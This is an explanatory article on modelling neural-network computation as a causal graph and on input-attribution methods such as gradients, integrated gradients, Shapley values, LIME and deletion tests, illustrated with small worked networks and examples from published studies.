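# Causal graph models of neural network computation and input-attribution explanations

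## What it means to treat a network as a causal graph

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units (neurons). Training adjusts the weight, or strength, of each connection between units, and a large network has billions of weights. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any input, but it is harder to see why the network produced that output. Researchers have developed two main kinds of explanation. Input attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a table column) a score for its contribution to the output. Causal-graph methods describe the computation as a system of causes and effects, and researchers can change the system's internal parts one at a time.

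The vocabulary of causal-graph methods comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, which is usually applied to questions about drugs, hiring and public policy. The same terms apply to neural networks with little adjustment.

### Variables, functions and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives in research on neural networks, gives the standard form. The model has internal variables V, external inputs U with a probability distribution over them, and one equation for each internal variable:

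V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i)

Here PA_i is the set of direct causes, or parents, of V_i, and U_i is the external input to V_i. All the randomness comes from U, so once U has its values, the functions determine everything else.

A causal graph is the diagram of such a model, with one node per variable and one arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The model's functions determine the arrows. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) draw an arrow from Y to X when changing Y alone changes X for at least one setting of the other variables. In one of their examples, the variables are a digit from 0 to 9 and a truth value that is true if the digit exceeds 5. The graph has a single arrow, from the digit to the truth value.

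An intervention, written do(x = a), sets the variable x to a chosen value a by replacing its function with a constant, then recomputes everything downstream. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into x and keeps the arrows out of it. Someone who observes that the truth value is "true" can conclude that the digit is at least 6, but someone who sets it to "true" learns nothing about the digit, which stays the same.

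### A feedforward network in these terms

In a feedforward network, values pass in one direction, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. A common activation function is ReLU, which returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise.

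A feedforward network is already a list of variables with a function for each. The neurons are the nodes, and each nonzero weight is an arrow from one neuron to another. A neuron's mechanism, the function that computes it from its parents, is the activation function applied to their weighted sum. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) state the proposition that every feedforward network has a corresponding structural causal model. They call this step trivial. Their short proof writes each layer as a function of the previous layer, and the input layer as a function of external variables U, which stand for whatever produced the data.

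Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs can share an external variable as a common cause but do not cause one another. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours because the same object produced them, but recolouring one patch of an image does not change the patch beside it. They use this assumption to build a measure of an input's average causal effect, which a later section covers.

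The nodes need not be single neurons. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network with one variable per layer:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

The input X is the only random quantity, so a given input and intervention determine every activation (the value a neuron takes) and the output. Asiaee then describes common laboratory operations in causal terms. Setting a neuron to zero is an intervention of the kind just defined. Replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a simpler formula is a "soft" intervention, which changes a function without making it constant. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another, also sets a variable to a chosen value.

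*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the causal model as a network paired with an input distribution, such as arithmetic prompts or images from one domain. A different distribution doesn't alter the network's functions, but it can change any effect averaged over inputs.

A recurrent network reuses its hidden state at the next time step, so its diagram contains a loop, and a causal model with loops may not determine a single distribution over its variables. Unrolling the network, with a separate copy of each neuron for every time step, removes the loop because all arrows then point forward in time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that the assumption that inputs do not cause one another fails in sequence prediction, where the output at one step becomes the input at the next.

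### Total effects and path effects

The total effect of a variable on the output is the change in the output, through all paths together, when the variable changes from a baseline value. A path effect is the change through one path, with the others held fixed.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, explains why someone would want both. His first example is a birth-control pill that doctors suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill therefore raises the risk directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, so its total effect depends on how likely the women in the study were to become pregnant. Pearl considers the direct effect more useful for scientific explanation because it reflects a stable biological relationship.

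A very small invented network, the two-path network, has the same shape. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2

At the input (3, 1), h1 is 4, h2 is 2 and y is 2. We then raise x1 from 3 to 5 and leave x2 at 1.

| Value of x1 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for both hidden neurons | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 for both hidden neurons | 6 | 4 | 2 |
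| 5 for h1, 3 for h2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 for h1, 5 for h2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The total effect of the change is zero. The path effect through h1 is +2, because y rises from 2 to 4 when only h1 receives the new value, and the path effect through h2 is −2. Someone who looked only at the output would see no response to x1, although both hidden neurons changed.

The last two rows use a method that *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes as deactivating a path, in which the variable keeps the same value along that path in both terms of the comparison. An experimenter can do this in the two-path network by patching. The experimenter runs the network on (5, 1), records h1 = 6, then runs it on (3, 1) with h1 set to 6. The output is 4, as in the table.

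Here the two path effects add up to the total effect because the output is the difference of h1 and h2. In networks with more layers, they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he also takes a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only in the presence of aspirin. If he gets the drug but his aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If he gets the aspirin without the drug, and aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is zero too. Yet the drug does make him recover when he takes aspirin with it, so the total effect is not zero, whereas in the two-path network two nonzero path effects cancel.

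The aspirin case also shows that a direct effect depends on the values at which the other variables are held. Pearl calls the effect "natural" if the intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had under the baseline, and "controlled" if the experimenter picks the value. For this patient, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin present is nonzero. In the two-path network the two effects are equal, because raising h1 by 2 raises y by 2 whatever the value of h2.

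### Removing the hidden neurons

A causal model of a network can also leave out the hidden neurons. To marginalise them, one substitutes each hidden neuron's formula into the formulas that use it, layer by layer, until each output is a function of the inputs alone. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove as a corollary that this works for every feedforward network. The resulting diagram has arrows directly from the inputs to the outputs.

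For the two-path network the substitution gives

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the graph shrinks to two arrows, x1 → y and x2 → y. Whenever x1 is larger than the absolute value of x2, both ReLUs are active and the formula simplifies to y = 2·x2. This is why x1 had no total effect at (3, 1). The arrow from x1 must stay all the same, because x1 matters elsewhere: with x2 at 3, raising x1 from 1 to 2 raises y from 4 to 5.

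The reduced model gives the same results as the full model for any intervention on the inputs. It cannot express do(h1 = 6) or the two path effects, because it no longer contains h1. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of treating a network as a causal model, either as inputs and outputs only or as the whole computational graph with its intermediate variables. Much of the disagreement over input scores and causal graphs is about how much an explanation loses when it leaves out the intermediate variables.

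### A graph that is already known

In medicine or economics, researchers usually don't know the causal graph. They must infer which variables cause which, using data from a system that they can only partly observe and manipulate a little. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) contrasts interventions in the world, which test an unknown causal model, with interventions on a network's neurons, which show links from each neuron to everything downstream of it and so only reproduce the architecture that the engineers wrote down.

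Control is just as complete. Geiger and colleagues point out that, unlike with weather, brains or economies, researchers can measure and manipulate the small-scale variables of a network with perfect precision. Pearl's paper shows what this is worth. To measure a natural direct effect in a patient, one would have to compare the same person's recovery without the drug and with it, while holding aspirin both times at the level that person takes without the drug. A trial can rarely test one person under both conditions. A network can run on the same input a thousand times, with one activation different each time. (All this presupposes access to the weights, which outsiders often lack for commercial models.)

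Tull and colleagues think that treating a network as a causal model clarifies matters but adds nothing new to causal theory, because every variable can be observed and there are no impossible experiments whose results must be predicted. That seems right about the theory, but the experiments are still useful, because we can know that an arrow exists without knowing what it contributes. Tull and colleagues also note that in a trained deep network almost every input has some influence on almost every output. The graph alone therefore rules out very little, and the strength of the influences matters more.

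### Choosing the variables

In a drug trial, variables such as dose, headache and recovery are named from the start, whereas in a neural network only the inputs and outputs are. Geiger and colleagues observe that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights and activation functions account for every aspect of its behaviour. Knowing those facts does not give a person any understanding of the principles behind that behaviour.

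Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) made the same complaint about the neuron-level graph in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They accept that it is technically correct but say it "serves poorly as a model for explanation". When a network detects a pedestrian in a photograph, for example, a person may want to know whether the pedestrian's head mattered. A graph whose only nodes are neurons has no variable for the head, so a true statement about which neuron caused the detection may not answer the question.

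Researchers have tried several kinds of node:

- Neurons, or larger components such as layers and modules, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists as the usual candidates. The architecture supplies them ready-made, but they may have no meaning that a person can state.
- Learned features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. A second model, trained on the activations, extracts them. Harradon and colleagues built concept-level graphs in this way.
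- The variables of an algorithm. A network that adds three numbers might have, somewhere in its activations, a quantity that behaves like the sum of the first two. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) writes such an algorithm as a small causal model of its own, and causal abstraction is the theory of when the small model and the network match.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a causal graph that explains a network's computation graph and is much smaller than it.

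The choice of variables affects the graph's causal paths as well as its readability. Harradon and colleagues imagine inserting two linear layers into a network, with weight matrices that are inverses of each other. The activations between the two layers could be any linear recombination of the old ones, and the output would not change. The hidden layer of the two-path network can likewise be described by the sum s = h1 + h2 and the difference d = h1 − h2, so that y = d. At the input (3, 1), s is 6 and d is 2. Raising x1 to 5 changes s to 10 and leaves d at 2. In this description x1 affects only s, which has no arrow to the output, so there are no opposing paths to cancel.

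Both descriptions are correct, and each translates into the other without loss. The path effects of +2 and −2 belong to the graph whose nodes are h1 and h2. One can argue for preferring the neurons as variables because ReLU acts on each of them separately, but the input-output behaviour cannot settle that choice. Tull and colleagues also question a common assumption behind the search for better variables, that a successfully trained network must have learned meaningful intermediate quantities.

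### Causes in the network and causes in the world

A causal model of a network describes how the network computes its outputs, not what causes the events recorded in its data. A few runs of a network can show whether changing the "smoker" field of a medical record changes its prediction of lung disease, but those runs can't establish whether smoking causes lung disease. Even though smoking does cause it, a network could predict the disease well from coughs and stained fingers and give the smoking field no weight.

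Questions about the network and questions about the world involve different causal graphs. A feedforward network for Pearl's pill example could predict thrombosis from two inputs, whether a woman takes the pill and whether she is pregnant. No arrow runs between the inputs, so switching the pill input on does not change the pregnancy input. In the world, taking the pill changes the chance of pregnancy, which in turn affects the risk of thrombosis. Even if all the network's predictions were accurate, the total effect of the pill input on its output would omit the path through pregnancy.

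Tull and colleagues give a similar example. A model predicts a person's risk of a stroke within five years from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index, and puts it at 15%. An attribution method scores the four inputs at −0.3, +0.2, +0.2 and −0.1. Even if 15% is exactly the true risk, it would be foolish to choose a new job or exercise routine based on the scores, because changing one of these things in life may change the others, and because the model may have picked up a correlation with no causal basis. They call this error a category mistake and do not blame the attribution method.

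Bank loans are a less clear case. If a model's output determines who gets a loan, a true causal claim about the model is also a true claim about how to get one. In an example that Tull and colleagues discuss, the bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with a salary £5,000 higher and two pets. An applicant who then gets the pets may improve their chance of approval without becoming any more likely to repay.

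## The case for scoring individual inputs

Input attribution uses the reduced causal model of the previous section, whose arrows run directly from the inputs to the output, and puts a number on each arrow for one particular prediction. For a network F and an input x = (x1, …, xn), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline x′ as a list of numbers (a1, …, an), where ai is the contribution of xi to the prediction F(x). The baseline represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image. People usually assign blame in this way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause.

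The definition leaves open what counts as a contribution, and the main methods differ on exactly that.

### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient of the output with respect to an input, ∂F/∂xi, is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used it to explain image classifiers. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. The paper's saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most.

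A single backward pass through the network computes the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but their network had been trained only on image labels, not on object locations. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents the method, but says that raw maps tend to be noisy.

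Occlusion replaces an input, or a patch of inputs, with a baseline value and records the drop in the output:

F(x) − F(x with xi set to x′i)

This is the total effect of xi, with the other inputs at their actual values. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel, so the strongest internal feature was a misleading guide to what the classification depended on.

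Occlusion can miss inputs that can substitute for each other. If F = max(x1, x2) and both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both score zero.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient for an input can be zero even when that input accounts for the whole change in output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline x = 0.

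Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xi] dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. With several inputs, all of them move together from their baseline values to their actual ones, and each input's score is its share of the resulting change in the output. In practice, people approximate the integral by averaging the gradient over 20 to 300 points on the line, though Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

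### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Suppose that we switch on the inputs one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base their SHAP scores on the standard formula:

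φi = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of 0.5, whereas occlusion gave both zero.

A network needs a value for every input, so treating an input as absent requires choosing what to put in its place. Lundberg and Lee average the output over values that the absent inputs might take, which raises difficulties, covered in the next section, when inputs depend on one another. The calculations below give absent inputs their baseline values.

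Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. LIME switches off random parts of the input, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and records the output each time. It then finds the simple model g that minimises

L(F, g, π) + Ω(g)

L is the squared error between g and F on the samples, π gives more weight to samples close to the original input, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of words. When g is linear, its coefficients are the scores. They show the user which few words or patches best predict the output near this input.

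Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features LIME should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. A procedure that removed one feature at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction, as can happen with max(x1, x2).

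Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values exactly under one particular weighting of the samples, though not under the weighting that Ribeiro and colleagues chose.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues found attribution methods hard to judge by experiment, because a strange score may reflect a strange network and not a bad method. They therefore listed properties that a good method ought to have:

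- **Completeness.** The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- **Sensitivity.** If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature on which the function never depends gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.
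- **Linearity.** The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.

Gradients fail sensitivity on the flat function above, and occlusion fails completeness, but integrated gradients satisfy all five. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line guarantees symmetry.

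Lundberg and Lee prove a uniqueness theorem too. They require the scores to add up to the prediction and absent features to score zero. They also require consistency, which means that if a network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its score must not fall. For a given way of handling absent features, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

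Implementation invariance matters most for the comparison with causal graphs, because it means attributions cannot depend on how the hidden neurons are arranged. Its defenders consider this a virtue. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output to the inputs, which is defined without reference to implementation. A network often has more parameters than its function requires, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function. Two such networks would make the same decision about any given loan applicant, so it would be odd for the applicant's explanation to depend on which network was used.

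Sundararajan and colleagues show what can go wrong with two small networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks compute the same function, because the expressions inside their outer ReLUs differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both outputs are zero. At (3, 1) both output 1. DeepLIFT, an earlier method, passes credit back through the layers using ratios of changes from the baseline instead of gradients. With the baseline (0, 0), the argument of the first network's outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the credit and gives (1.5, −0.5). In the second network the argument rises by only 1, from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT does not halve the credit and gives (2, −1). Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

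*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance. A method with this property gives each input the same score under both descriptions of the two-path network in the previous section, even though their path effects differ.

### Scores for the two-path network

The two-path network computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Its output is 2 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

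Near (3, 1) the formula simplifies to y = 2·x2, so the gradient is 0 for x1 and 2 for x2.

Integrated gradients uses the points (3α, α) on the line from the baseline. After the starting point, x1 is larger than x2, so y = 2·x2 and the gradient stays at (0, 2). Multiplying each input's change from the baseline by its gradient gives 3 × 0 = 0 for x1 and 1 × 2 = 2 for x2.

Shapley values need the output for each combination of present and absent inputs. These are y(0, 0) = 0, y(3, 0) = 0, y(0, 1) = 1 and y(3, 1) = 2. There are two orders in which to switch the inputs on:

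| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The scores (0, 2) and (0.5, 1.5) both add up to 2. For inputs of zero or more, the network computes x2 + min(x1, x2), and at (3, 1) each term contributes 1. Both methods credit the first term to x2, so the scores differ only in how they divide the minimum. As the two inputs grow together along the line, x2 is always the smaller, so the minimum equals x2 and integrated gradients give x1 no credit. When we switch the inputs on one at a time, the minimum stays at zero until both are on, so whichever input we switch on second gets the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets half.

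Both calculations are correct. Completeness fixes the sum of the inputs' scores but not how that sum is divided among them. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same disagreement for min(x1, x2) and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

The two uniqueness theorems are compatible because Shapley values depend only on the four outputs above, whereas integrated gradients depend on how the function behaves between the corresponding inputs. The function x2 + x1·x2/3 has the same four outputs and so the same Shapley values, but its integrated gradients are (0.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 2). Integrated gradients therefore violate Lundberg and Lee's consistency. Shapley values average over several paths, so they are not a single-path method.

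Occlusion gives the two inputs scores of 1 and 2, which add up to more than the change in the output. A LIME fit that weights the four combinations equally gives scores of 0.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −0.25, so it predicts 1.75 at (3, 1), where the true output is 2. Giving more weight to combinations near (3, 1) moves the LIME scores towards the occlusion scores.

### What people can do with the scores

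Input scores concern things a user can see and often change. A loan applicant knows what a salary is, and a doctor can check whether the highlighted part of a retinal photograph is a lesion.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case where the classifier with higher test accuracy generalised worse. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism posts. A second classifier, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on the same kind of test but 69.0% on religious and atheist websites, where the first scored 57.3%. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning usually picked the better classifier after seeing LIME's explanations. In another experiment, workers marked words for deletion over three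 rounds, taking about 11 minutes in all, and the retrained classifiers generalised much better.

They also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After the students saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. They judged the same photographs both times, so part of the change may have come from looking a second time.

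Scores have also exposed design faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a chemistry network and found identical scores for several atoms in the same molecule, although those atoms had different neighbours. This suggested a fault, but they had to read the architecture to find that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

Another advantage is that occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values need only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas gradients and integrated gradients require differentiating the network. An outsider can apply the first three methods to a commercial model whose weights are secret, and the same code works for a neural network or a forest of decision trees.

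Attribution methods vary widely in how much computation they need. A gradient takes one backward pass. In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about 10 minutes to explain one from a large image network. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of inputs. They can be estimated by sampling orders in which to add the inputs, but each order takes 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

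Sundararajan and colleagues want to understand a network's input-output behaviour, and they say that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

### Deletion and insertion tests

Axioms cannot show whether a method picks out the right pixels in a real photograph. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two tests of this, along with a method that scores pixels by covering random parts of an image. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest score downwards and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share removed. A fast drop, which gives a small area under the curve, counts as good. The insertion test starts from an almost empty image and restores pixels in the same order, and a large area counts as good.

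Earlier tests compared saliency maps with boxes that people drew around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a network may recognise a car partly by the road, in which case a correct explanation would score lower for highlighting the road. Deletion and insertion avoid this problem because they measure the network's response.

The result depends on how one removes a pixel. An oval region restored onto a plain background, for example, can look like a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected more broadly that a score may drop in such tests merely because the altered image resembles nothing in the training data.

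The two tests can also favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that insertion rewards spread-out maps, and that this helps explain why RISE does best on insertion while the paper's own method does best on deletion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine both results. Both papers prefer deletion because it starts from the real image.

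Both tests use only the order of the scores. In the two-path network, integrated gradients and Shapley values both rank x2 first. Deleting x2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, and then deleting x1 leaves it at 0. The tests therefore can't distinguish the scores (0, 2) from (0.5, 1.5). They would also give the same result for any other network that computes the same function.

### Attribution for language models

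A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision-language model also reads image patches as tokens. Attribution for these models scores each token of the prompt for its influence on the response. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking a model reveals what it relied on. They gave eleven frontier models a question along with a user's suggested answer. They then applied occlusion to that piece of the prompt, counting the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it present, but at most once in four tries without it.

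The models' own statements matched the test poorly. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it was influential and in 65% of those where it was not. Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on labels from the removal test, and these reached 0.85 to 0.90. So a model can learn to report influence fairly well, but these models learned from an external measurement of it. Like occlusion, the removal test misses the influence of a suggestion that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, and counts it as non-influential.

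A long response complicates attribution, because a prompt token can affect an early sentence of the model's reasoning, which then affects the answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, designed a method called VTRACE for this problem in vision-language models. It works in three steps:

1. From the model's attention weights and activations, it estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token.
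2. It adds up the contributions along all chains of tokens, including those that pass through the generated reasoning.
3. It rescales the image scores against the text scores, according to how much the probability of the response falls when the image or the text is masked.

In one example, the relevant evidence was an officer's cap. It ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution and 2nd when all the chains were added up.

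Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, mainly using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They kept each response fixed, removed prompt tokens (deletion) or restored them (insertion) in order of score, and measured the average probability per token that the model gave to the original response. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE's average area under the probability curve was 7.1% higher than the runner-up's on insertion and 18.0% lower on deletion, both of which indicate better rankings. In a separate test of the method's parts, removing the indirect chains lowered the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470 and raised the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. Scoring a whole response took about 0.26 seconds.

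VTRACE did about as well when the model's answer was wrong as when it was right. It should, because its scores are meant to measure what the response depended on, not whether it was correct. Yuan and colleagues have not yet tested it on prompts with several images, very long contexts or agents that act over many steps.

These results weaken the argument from access. VTRACE uses the model's internal activations, as do most of the methods Yuan and colleagues compared it with. ReAGent, which only replaces tokens and reruns the model, had the lowest insertion score on all six benchmarks when image and text tokens were ranked together.

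## Measuring the causal effect of each input

Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat how much an input contributed to an output as "an inherently causal question". They answer it by intervening on the reduced model, which has no hidden neurons, to set one input at a time to a chosen value.

Occlusion already measures an input's causal effect for a single example, with the other inputs held at their actual values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the result an individual causal effect, and treat the gradient as the same quantity for a very small change in the input. They object to both measures because the other inputs' values can hide how much the tested input matters.

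### The average causal effect

Their own measure averages over the other inputs:

ACE(xi = a) = E[y | do(xi = a)] − baseline

The first term is the network's average output when xi is set to a in every example and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the average of this quantity over all the values that an experimenter might give xi. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat every value in the input's range as equally likely unless they have further information. A positive score means that setting xi to a raises the output more than a typical intervention on xi does. If the average output is the same for every value of xi, every score is zero.

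One could compute the first term by putting a into every training example and running the network each time. That is slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there:

E[y | do(xi = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H C)

Here f is the reduced network, and μ is the average input with its i-th entry replaced by a. H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ. C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the inputs vary together. Its row and column for xi are zero because xi is fixed. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. The slope terms are zero because deviations from the average cancel. Another shortcut avoids computing H, and on a digit classifier with four hidden layers it cut the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

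The estimate depends on the assumption that inputs do not cause one another. Setting xi then leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, so their averages and covariances can be computed once from the training data. The expansion also assumes smooth activation functions. In a network made only of ReLUs and weighted sums, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the estimate reduces to the output at the average input.

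Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeat the calculation over a range of values for each input and fit a polynomial to the resulting curve. For a network that classifies iris flowers, the curves showed that small petals favoured one species and large petals another, as in a decision tree trained on the same data. Each curve describes the network's behaviour over the whole dataset.

Averaging can also hide an effect. Suppose the values of x2 in the two-path network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), are spread evenly around zero. Raising x1 from 1 to 2 raises y from 4 to 5 when x2 is 3, and lowers it from −4 to −5 when x2 is −3. Such changes cancel, so the average causal effect of x1 is zero at every value of x1. A zero score doesn't prove that an input has no effect on the output.

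### Who gets the credit for an interaction

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the function y = ab to criticise integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients gives a and b scores of 3.5 and 7.5 for the input (3, 5), and 51 and 245 for (3, 100). (The paper prints slightly lower numerical approximations.) The score for a rises from 3.5 to 51 even though a and its baseline are the same in both cases. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this misleading because, in their view, the entire change in y comes from b.

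That is true of the change from (3, 5) to (3, 100), but neither set of scores measures that change. With (3, 5) as the baseline for (3, 100), integrated gradients gives a score of 0 to a and 285 to b, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues think it should. Part of the dispute is therefore about which change the user wants to explain.

From the baseline a = 2, b = 2, changing a alone to 3 raises y by 2, and changing b alone to 5 raises it by 6. Making both changes raises y by 11. The separate effects add up to 8, so the other 3 units come from the interaction between a and b.

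| Input | a alone | b alone | Extra from both together | Integrated gradients (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3.5, 7.5 |
| (3, 100) | 2 | 196 | 98 | 51, 245 |

When y = ab, integrated gradients splits the extra change from moving both inputs together equally between them, while the average causal effect leaves it out. If a and b each average 2, both in the data and over the possible interventions, then a = 3 scores 2 whatever b is. The scores therefore lack completeness. At (3, 5) they add up to 8, although the output is 11 higher than at (2, 2). Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this because they want to measure causal strength, not divide up a total. However, someone who wants to know why y is 300 at (3, 100) may reasonably think that a deserves more than 2, because moving a back to 2 would lower the output by 100.

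A third option is to report the interaction separately. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, explain a prediction with a causal graph that has a node for each group of inputs acting together. The effect of a group S is

w(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself, and v(T) is the output when only the inputs in T are present. For the pair at (3, 5) this gives 15 − 6 − 10 + 4 = 3, as in the table. The effects of all the groups add up to the output, and they also reproduce it when any of the inputs are absent. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ groups, so the graph is useful only if most effects are close to zero, which Ren and colleagues argue is the case in trained networks.

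### An input that the network ignored

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared the two methods on a small recurrent network that read sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were close to +1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around zero. The network classified 98.94% of the sequences correctly. Integrated gradients gave positive scores to all three informative numbers. The average causal effect gave positive scores to the first two but, in what looked like a mistake, zero to the third.

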